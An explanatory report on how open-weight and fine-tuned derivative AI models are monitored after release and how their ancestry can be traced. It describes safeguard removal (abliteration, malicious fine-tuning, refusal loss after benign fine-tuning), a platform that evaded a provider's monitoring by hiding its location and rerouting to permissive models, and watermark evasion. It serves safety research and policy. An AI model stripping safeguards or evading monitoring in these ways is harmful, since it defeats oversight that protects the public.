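# Safety monitoring of open-weight and fine-tuned AI models: who should watch the derivatives

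## What are derivative models, and how is an original model monitored?

A derivative model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model made by changing another model's weights. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Companies, researchers and hobbyists make derivatives of both kinds to get versions that write better code, answer a particular firm's customers or refuse fewer requests.

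Safety monitoring means finding out, after a model's release, what harm it does and who uses it to do harm, and telling people who can act on the findings. The developer of a closed model does most of this itself, since every request passes through its machines. Derivatives are harder to monitor because the organisation that trained the original may have no way to watch versions it did not make, and the people who made them may have neither the staff nor a legal duty to do so. Medicines regulators faced a similar problem when manufacturers began to sell copies of drugs that other companies had developed and tested.

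### How one model becomes another

A language model starts with random weights. Its developer repeatedly feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons. The trained weights are numbers stored in files. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the files online on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). From then on, anyone with enough hardware could run the model without sending requests to Moonshot.

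Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller body of text, chosen for some purpose. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the modifier (the person or firm making the change) trains two thin tables, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of width 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent as many, so a modifier can distribute a small file that turns the original model into the modified one.

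Merging combines models that share an ancestor, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights, and needs no new training data. Compression reduces the memory and computation a model needs by storing each weight less precisely or deleting the weights that matter least. Storing weights in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file to a quarter of its size. A modifier can also edit weights directly. In "abliteration", the modifier finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce it.

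Distillation is a borderline case. A developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so on a strict definition it is not a derivative, but it does pick up abilities from the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese group Alibaba drew more than 151 million exchanges from Anthropic's closed Claude models between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used material of this kind to train three versions of its own Qwen models. Anthropic objected to the fraudulent accounts behind the campaign but accepts distillation in general as a legitimate training method. Its own experiments also suggested that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that barely touch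 on either subject, without gaining Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and this is only its side of the story.

### Who handles a model on its way to a user

The original developer trains the first model. A modifier changes it and may publish the result on a model hub such as Hugging Face, where people upload and download model files. A host runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its work, and a user types a request. One organisation can fill several of these roles. The developer of a closed model is normally also its host, and nearly all of its ability to monitor comes from hosting.

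Modifiers are the most mixed group of the six. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes downstream developers as a global group that ranges from individuals to large corporations and is likely to grow. The paper's term covers people who only build software around a model as well as those who change its weights. Modifiers can add risk, even unintentionally, by making a model more capable or by weakening its safety features. They may know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes, and its developers cannot foresee every change.

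### Monitoring a model that stays on its developer's servers

Anthropic's published descriptions of its own practice show what monitoring a closed model involves. Software checks requests and answers as they pass through the system. Some of it compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Classifiers, programs that estimate whether an exchange belongs to a forbidden category, can block it immediately.

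Staff and software then act against accounts. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans (Anthropic, 2026). The bans cover breaches of any of the company's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so the total is a better measure of enforcement volume than of dangerous conduct.

Anthropic shares some of its findings with outside organizations. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. Fingerprint matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018. Anthropic also shares intelligence about other kinds of misuse with governments and rival developers.

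The last component is retesting. In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could help a skilled person with dangerous biology. After testing more recent models, Anthropic was no longer sure of this, and it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on biological research. Because the model runs on Anthropic's servers, the company can change the safeguards for every user at once. It can also withdraw a model. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, a researcher who had been planning bird flu experiments with it had to move to another version.

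An investigation from May 2026 shows the parts working together. A biological classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways related to how easily it spreads and how well it evades immunity. The application indicated that the researchers were civilians but located the work at a military institute, and this mismatch led Anthropic's staff to investigate who had sent the request. They found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform hid its location by routing traffic through machines in the United States and hid its content by using a service that retained no data. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities.

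The success was partial, because the operator was back within days and later rewrote the platform to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate what share of misuse its monitoring catches. Of the five biology cases it described, three went ahead with little or no interference from the classifier. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot determine a user's intent in such research, and that a provider also needs some retained data and evidence about accounts and institutions.

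### What disappears when the weights are public

If the platform's operator had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the original developer would have had no requests to classify, no account to investigate or ban, and nothing to report to the authorities. The model would have had a filter only if the operator had chosen to install one. It would have kept the refusals the developer had trained into its weights, though people who modify models can often remove them. The developer could not have recalled the model either, because downloaded copies keep working.

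After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still test its own copy and receive reports from outsiders. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries, a finding that came from the security company CrowdStrike rather than from DeepSeek. Outside reports help only if the developer reads them. Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Mindgard said that Moonshot had not answered its warning.

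Another of Anthropic's cases shows the limits of a developer's control. A consultant in Mali, probably working for the state intelligence service, used Claude to write the software for a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the programming help but did not affect the finished platform, because it ran on a local model on the operator's premises.

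A developer that cannot monitor a model after release has more reason to change it beforehand. Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November 2026, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

Closed models have drawbacks too. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models while investigating a break-in of its servers because the safeguards on closed models wrongly classified its work as an attack, as CBS News also reported. In an industry letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argued that startups, universities and public institutions can build on open-weight models without training their own from scratch.

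### How many derivatives there are, and who uses them

Nobody has a full count of derivative models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), put the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone at more than 100,000 on Hugging Face in March 2026. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, put the family's downloads at more than 700 million. Neither figure measures use, because one enthusiast can upload dozens of variants that nobody runs, and a company's software may download the same model repeatedly.

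Evidence about use comes largely from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. An earlier OpenRouter study, summarised by Quartz, found that Chinese open models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly traffic over a year and came near 30 per cent in some weeks. Fedasiuk's statement that Chinese models reached 30 per cent of "global AI workloads" by the end of 2025 looks more like those peak weeks than the average. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models, so they probably favour open weights more than the economy at large does, which would make its figures too high. Its records also miss every model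 that a company runs on its own machines, which would make them too low. No public figure shows which error is larger.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were widely used and also that much of this use was hard to track. The two Republican chairmen compared the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argued that the models are worse in one respect, because a company can download a model, which is then "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

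A clear example of a derivative model is Composer 2, which Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, released in March 2026. Anysphere said it could perform comparably to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The company disclosed only later that it had started from a Moonshot model, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The base was Kimi K2.5, and Quartz described the arrangement as a licensed partnership. Moonshot was the original developer, Anysphere was the modifier, and a software firm that gave its programmers Cursor was a deployer. Before the disclosure, a programmer who noticed a problem with Composer 2 had no reason to report it to Moonshot.

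The committees also questioned the rental platform Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash. According to Uren, DoorDash told them that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and verifies the model files before use. These precautions are sensible for protecting DoorDash, but they would not by themselves alert anyone else who relies on the same model to a fault.

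The committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The term comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's components. The chairmen worry about dependence on China, and Uren found their account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". But their point about tracing applies whatever the country of origin, because an American open-weight model is just as easy to rename.

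### Four cases

Williams and colleagues doubted that a single approach could suit so varied a population of modifiers. Four cases cover most of the variety:

- Case A: a firm fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service. The firm supplies the examples, while the developer runs the training, keeps the new weights on its own servers and handles every request.
- Case B: a firm fine-tunes open weights and sells the result as an online product. The firm, or a host that it pays, handles the requests, and the original developer does not. Composer 2 is close to this.
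- Case C: an anonymous user uploads a modified model to a hub. Anyone can download it, and the uploader has no view of what they do with it. CBS News found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search word "abliterated", though that is a count of labels and not of models that someone has tested.
- Case D: an organisation modifies a model and runs it privately. Only the organisation handles the requests, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. The Malian platform resembles this case, although Anthropic did not say whether the operator had altered the local model.

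A model can move from one case to another. The firm in Case B may have started from a file that an anonymous user uploaded in Case C, and an organisation may run a model privately for a year before deciding to sell it.

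## How much of what is known about an original model holds for its derivatives?

A firm that builds on someone else's model can usually consult the original developer's published test results, but how well they apply to the new model depends on what they measured. The maker of a generic drug may rely on the reference product's evidence after proving that the two products are equivalent. A firm that modifies a model cannot do the same, because it sets out to make the model behave differently. The original model's abilities mostly carry over to a derivative, which may also gain new ones. Refusals of harmful requests do not carry over reliably. Filters and account checks do not carry over at all, because they are separate from the weights.

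### What the model can do

Models acquire most of their knowledge in their original training, on trillions of tokens, and fine-tuning usually adds comparatively little text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on open-weight safety, concludes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. If tests show that an original model can find flaws in software or troubleshoot a virology experiment, it is sensible to assume that its derivatives can too.

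A finding that the original model cannot do something is much weaker evidence about its derivatives. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it produce many answers and choosing the best. It compares them by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C performs as well after the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than one per cent of the original training.

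Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent as much computation as Toolformer's original training. Gains from so little computation are a difficulty for EU rules that use training compute to help decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

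Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also tend to be narrow, since a calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training improves it generally. The survey is three years old, and developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into models before release, which probably leaves less for a modifier to add at low cost. The survey advised developers to keep a "safety buffer", meaning that they should apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

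Some developers try to make a model's inability last by removing dangerous material from its training data. According to Casper and colleagues, this works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. But in one experiment they cite, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them well when given a textbook or scientific paper. A modifier or deployer who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore undo the developer's precaution without changing the weights.

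### How the model responds to harmful requests

Models learn to refuse harmful requests in a later and much smaller stage of training, and refusals are easier to lose than knowledge. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that someone who fine-tunes a model can weaken its refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models' replies became more harmful, though the increase was smaller than when the training examples were themselves harmful.

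Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training as its weights change, or the new examples, in which every request gets a helpful answer, may conflict with its training to refuse some requests. The GPT-3.5 result matters for Case A, in which a firm fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service. The model's refusals weakened even though OpenAI ran the training on its own servers and let the customer set only the number of passes through the data.

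Later measurements vary widely. *SafeGene* (2026) tested five model families and found that ordinary task fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer, from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent. The fine-tuned models were about 90 per cent accurate on their new tasks, so a firm that checked only task performance would have missed the problem.

Two derivatives of the same original model can differ widely in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine, using high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.6 on the benchmark's measure of unsafe answers, and a derivative called UltraMedical scored 61.2. Another medical derivative of the same Llama model scored 4.8. A hospital could not have told which derivative it had from the original's score or from knowing that the derivative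 was medical. According to the paper, the damage depends on the objective of the fine-tuning as well as the subject of the data.

*DataRx* (2026) disputes some researchers' conclusion that well-meaning people are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when fine-tuning for a specific task. Its evidence comes from experiments with different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. The higher rate generally gave better results on the task, so a modifier who looks only at task performance would tend to choose it, regardless of its effect on safety.

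The most reassuring results come from Canada's National Research Council. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models, with between one and eight billion weights, on five harmless datasets. They tried four settings for each combination of model and dataset, 80 training runs in all, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before. The two largest were about where they had started, and a Qwen model that started out rather unsafe had improved. Accuracy was generally highest after the last pass, so practitioners would most likely use that version.

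The same experiments had a measurement problem. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer everything that way, even dangerous questions, with a single letter or word. The program that checked the answers for harm marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so it mistook a loss of ability for a loss of safety. A second program, which checked for refusals rather than harm, led to different conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institution, had found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results.

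Small differences between an original and its derivative therefore deserve some suspicion, and SafeGene's average rise of about eight points is not large by this standard. But the jump from 1.6 to 61.2 in UltraMedical is hard to attribute to noise. None of these studies drew a random sample of derivatives, so they can't show what share of the 100,000 or more Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face is less safe than the original. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closer than most, because it examines 14 small models from a census of that site instead of models made in a laboratory. However, it selected them for variety and good documentation, and well-documented models may well have more careful makers than undocumented ones.

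A model can also lose its safety without this showing in ordinary use. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmful output from image generators returned after harmless fine-tuning, while pictures often stayed as good and matched the user's request as closely or better. Modifiers who know about the problem can try to repair it. SafeGene's reusable set of weight corrections reduced the average attack success rate to 28.4 per cent with almost no change in accuracy. In the DataRx experiments, the common remedy of mixing safety examples into the training data helped some combinations of model and task, did little for others and made a few worse.

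Refusals hold up worst when people deliberately try to remove them. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports tests by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice in which deliberately altered open models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Developers have tried to train safeguards that resist such changes, but in Casper and colleagues' assessment, even the best have failed after modest further training whenever outside teams tested them, so the realistic aim is to make harmful modification harder.

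### What surrounds the model

A derivative has only the filters and account checks that its operator sets up. In Case A the operator is still the original developer, which may need to retest its filters if the fine-tuned model produces kinds of output that the original did not. In the other three cases the developer's safeguards are gone. Casper and colleagues consider filters worth publishing alongside open weights, but these work only while the operator leaves them on. A published result such as "our system blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests" may therefore depend on filters that the modifier never received. Modifiers need to know how the model performed with its filters off, and developers do not always publish this.

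Developers also cannot withdraw a faulty open-weight model once they have released it. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. Even if a developer publishes corrected weights, derivatives made from the old ones keep the fault until their modifiers rebuild them from the new version.

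### Testing for the worst case before release

Anyone who modifies an open-weight model can remove its refusals and filters, so testing the released version doesn't show how dangerous its derivatives could be. A developer can estimate that by making the most dangerous derivative it can and testing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

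They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's strongest internal training methods to make one version that almost never refused, one trained to be as capable as possible in biology with the help of web browsing, and one trained on 264 hacking exercises. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The threshold they used was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

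The biology version improved substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the researchers' estimate of expert performance, which was roughly 20 per cent. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

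The version trained for hacking barely improved. Its gains on professional-level exercises were within the margin of error, and neither it nor any other model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures were general, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and more training on hacking did not fix them. Repetition would help an attacker somewhat, but the model would need an estimated 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a copy of a program at home, but would risk discovery on a live system.

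According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. It then published the gpt-oss weights.

The design has some weak points, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. Their training dataset was fairly small and their software tools were basic, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Basing a release decision on comparison with rivals is also risky, because a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without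 any one release looking like a large step.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's worst-case testing method before release. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six that METR had marked as urgent. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed thresholds for the High level in biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not reveal them, so outsiders cannot use the scores to check its verdict. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR also noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. Other people could build on that more capable derivative, which the worst-case test would not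 have covered.

The result applies to one model at one point in time. Open-weight models have become much more capable since August 2025, and each new one needs its own test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), judging the worst-case risk of an open-weight model requires analyzing malicious fine-tuning. Few developers do this. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of published results from such pre-release tests for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

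Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion more systematically in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to the risks of releasing weights, then checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four standards, and most met none. A review like this could miss tests that a developer ran but did not publish, and the two papers are not fully independent because Casper worked on both. Still, anyone modifying a recent open-weight model will rarely find a published estimate of how dangerous a derivative of it could be.

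### What an incident in one derivative reveals about the others

An incident with a derivative can also be evidence about the original model and its other derivatives. How far that evidence applies again depends on whether the incident involved an ability, a refusal or a filter.

Suppose a modified model from a hub gives someone accurate help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and its maker had both removed the refusals and trained it on biology texts. Either the original already had the ability or the biology training added it. Asking the original the same question is a poor test, because it will probably refuse in either case, just as the released gpt-oss scored about zero on questions it could answer. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their biology version came from removing refusals and from web browsing, which suggests that the original is the more likely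 source. An investigator might therefore start with a 70 per cent probability that the original already had the ability.

The investigator then finds a second derivative of the same original, whose maker removed the refusals but added no biology. Say that this model would pass a test of the ability 80 per cent of the time if the original had it, and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. If the second model passes, Bayes' rule gives:

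(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 0.95

If it fails, the probability falls to 0.14 / 0.41, or about 0.34. The percentages are invented, but they show how much one well-chosen test can change the estimate. At 95 per cent, the incident concerns everyone who has built on the original, including firms whose products have nothing to do with biology, because their models probably have the ability too, and refusals may be the only safeguard against its use. At 34 per cent, investigators would do better to look at the modifier's training data.

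A model's failure to refuse is weaker evidence about related models. If a clinic reported dangerous advice from UltraMedical, the original Llama model's score of 1.6 and the other medical derivative's 4.8 would suggest that the fault came from how UltraMedical's maker trained it. The warning would matter most to people who used the same data and training objective, whichever model they started from. A filter failure matters to anyone who runs the same filter, even on an unrelated model.

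If several developers working independently, with different data and for different purposes, all find that their derivatives invent the same false drug dosage, the most likely source is the derivatives' common ancestor. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing which model each one was built from, and Anysphere did not at first disclose this for Composer 2.

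## Who can still see what a model does once its weights are public?

An investigator tracing a fault through a family of derivatives needs to know how the models behaved and which original each one came from. The companies that run the models hold most of the evidence about behaviour. Evidence about ancestry comes from the model files and whatever the modifiers choose to disclose.

### What each organisation can observe

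In Case A the developer sees everything that passes through its service, including the training examples and the account that pays for them. If it has promised not to retain data, it can still filter requests as they arrive but can't review them later. The firm sees what its customers ask and complain about.

Once the weights are public, the original developer can watch only the copies it runs itself. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that the developer of an open-weight model often also sells access to it, and can monitor those customers much as a closed-model developer would. For all other copies it has only download counts, comments on the model's page and complaints, and it may not make complaining easy. When a Reuters reporter asked Meta how people could report abuse of open models, the company declined to answer and pointed to its safety tools and its guide to responsible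 use, according to the Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026).

In Case B, the firm and any host it pays can read the requests, but hosts do not necessarily read them. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by George Balston for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reviewed the public documentation of five hosts. None of the five (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI) documented a compulsory safety filter on every request and answer. Where they offered filters, customers generally had to switch them on, call them separately or build them in. A host might screen traffic without saying so, but nothing requires it to, which is why several proposals would put duties on hosts and hubs.

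A hub handles files rather than requests. In Case C it can see what an anonymous user uploaded, from which account, and how often people download it. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, for passwords left in the files by mistake, and for Pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when loaded. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*, from the newsletter machinesagainsthumanity, cautions that these scans do not establish that a model behaves safely. NVIDIA, which publishes its own open-weight models, is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), so the hub's records may soon have a new owner.

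Private use, as in Case D, is easiest with small models, some of which fit on a laptop. RUSI estimated that the hardware for Kimi K3 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Most people who want a model of that size will therefore pay a host, which will be able to see their requests. Cheaper hardware and better compression will make it easier to run capable models privately, where no host can see the requests.

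| | Case A: fine-tuning through the developer's service | Case B: online product built on open weights | Case C: anonymous upload to a hub | Case D: private use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training examples, requests, answers, accounts | Download counts of the original, some complaints | The public page and its download count | At most, one more download of the original |
| Modifier | Its own examples, its customers' requests and complaints | Requests, answers, complaints | Download count, comments | Everything, if it keeps logs |
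| Host | Same as the original developer | Requests, answers, accounts | Nothing, unless a customer runs the model there | Nothing |
| Model hub | Nothing | Downloads of the original | Files, uploader's account, downloads, complaints | At most, a download of the original |
| Deployer | Its own requests and results | Its own requests and results | Its own requests and results | Same as the modifier |
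| Outside researchers | The product's answers | The product's answers | The files themselves | Nothing, unless the server is open to the internet |

Outside researchers can examine some models running on servers that are open to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. According to Reuters, they could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, in about a quarter of cases. They judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harm, which is slightly under two per cent of all the models they observed. They also found hundreds of models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. The study missed every server behind a firewall, and a system prompt shows what the operator intended rather than what users asked for.

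Other evidence comes from users' own accounts. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also reports that the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face had grown about tenfold since 2024. Neither an anecdote nor a count of available models shows how common harmful use is. RUSI observes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. But the developers of closed models are the ones with logs to search, so closed models would be overrepresented in the record even if criminals used both kinds equally.

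### How to tell which model a derivative came from

The easiest way to trace a derivative to its base model is to read what the modifier declared. Hugging Face's model pages have a field for the base model, and the site uses these entries to build family trees. Model names are a poor substitute because models that share a name can have different origins. According to Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026), public documentation identifies Qwen weights as the starting point for some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, while others started from Meta's Llama or from weights that NVIDIA developed itself.

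Uploaders can leave the field blank or fill it in falsely. Cisco, which sells network and security products, warns that a page may describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch, and that users are trusting claims nobody has checked. Nobody therefore knows how often these declarations are wrong. People also disagree about what counts as a derivative. Before publishing its own definition, Cisco found that one reviewer could call two models related while another called them independent, both with defensible reasons. Cisco's definition depends on whether one model's weights derive from another's, so it would presumably exclude distillation.

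Hashes and signatures give much firmer evidence, but only about whether a file is the one the developer released. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight changes the string completely. If a developer publishes the string, anyone can recompute it from their own copy and compare. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10^77. An intruder who replaced the file on a hub could replace the published string too, so the developer can also sign the string with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with a public key that a certificate ties to the developer's name.

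The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes signing models to build trust between their producers and users. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. But after any change to the weights, even harmless compression, the file no longer matches its signature. Signing can therefore confirm that a file is unchanged, but it can't identify the parent of a modified one. Whoever modifies a model could sign the new version together with a record of the parent's hash, but the signature would prove only who made the record, not that it was true.

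When nobody has kept such a record, investigators can compare the models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only their answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and counts how often they give the same output. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester compares the suspect with a group of them too, then checks whether the supposed parent agrees with it significantly more often than the closest unrelated model does. If the suspect agreed with the supposed parent on 62 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 48 per cent, the gap would be 14 percentage points. Chance would typically move that gap by only about two points, so this would be strong evidence of descent.

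In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had four billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models. Heavy fine-tuning for a very different task makes a derivative less similar to its base model, and a badly chosen comparison group can produce misleading results. The method suits Case B, where outsiders can query a product but cannot inspect its weights. It might have linked Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 before Anysphere disclosed the connection, unless Cursor's own instructions and filters altered the answers too much.

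Checking a suspected parent is much easier than searching for an unknown one. If a test caught 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flagged one per cent of unrelated models, comparing a new upload with 1,000 possible parents, only one of which is the true parent, would produce about ten false matches. The test would also miss the true parent about one time in seven.

Comparing weights should give stronger evidence, but it requires the files, which outsiders have in Case C and usually lack in Case B. Cisco released a free tool for this comparison, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the kit first compares the models' architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of their tables of weights. It treats identical architecture as a sign that the models are related, which could mislead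 if a developer had copied a published design and trained its own weights. The kit can then compare patterns in the weights themselves.

According to ClawdBytes' *The Problem Nobody Wants to Talk About* (2026), the kit found every ordinary derivative in testing, including models fine-tuned by a different organisation, and failed only after extreme changes to the architecture. That result does not measure how often the kit wrongly links unrelated models. The kit also cannot name a parent model that is missing from its database, which at first covered about 150 models.

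Developers can also mark a model on purpose. In one common design, a secret key selects a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the text-generating program favors those words. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 50 of them. A text with 90 would be about 6.5 standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance. This works well for a closed model, but anyone who runs the weights themselves can use a program that doesn't favor the selected words. Other marks are part of the weights, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt or a faint pattern of added noise.

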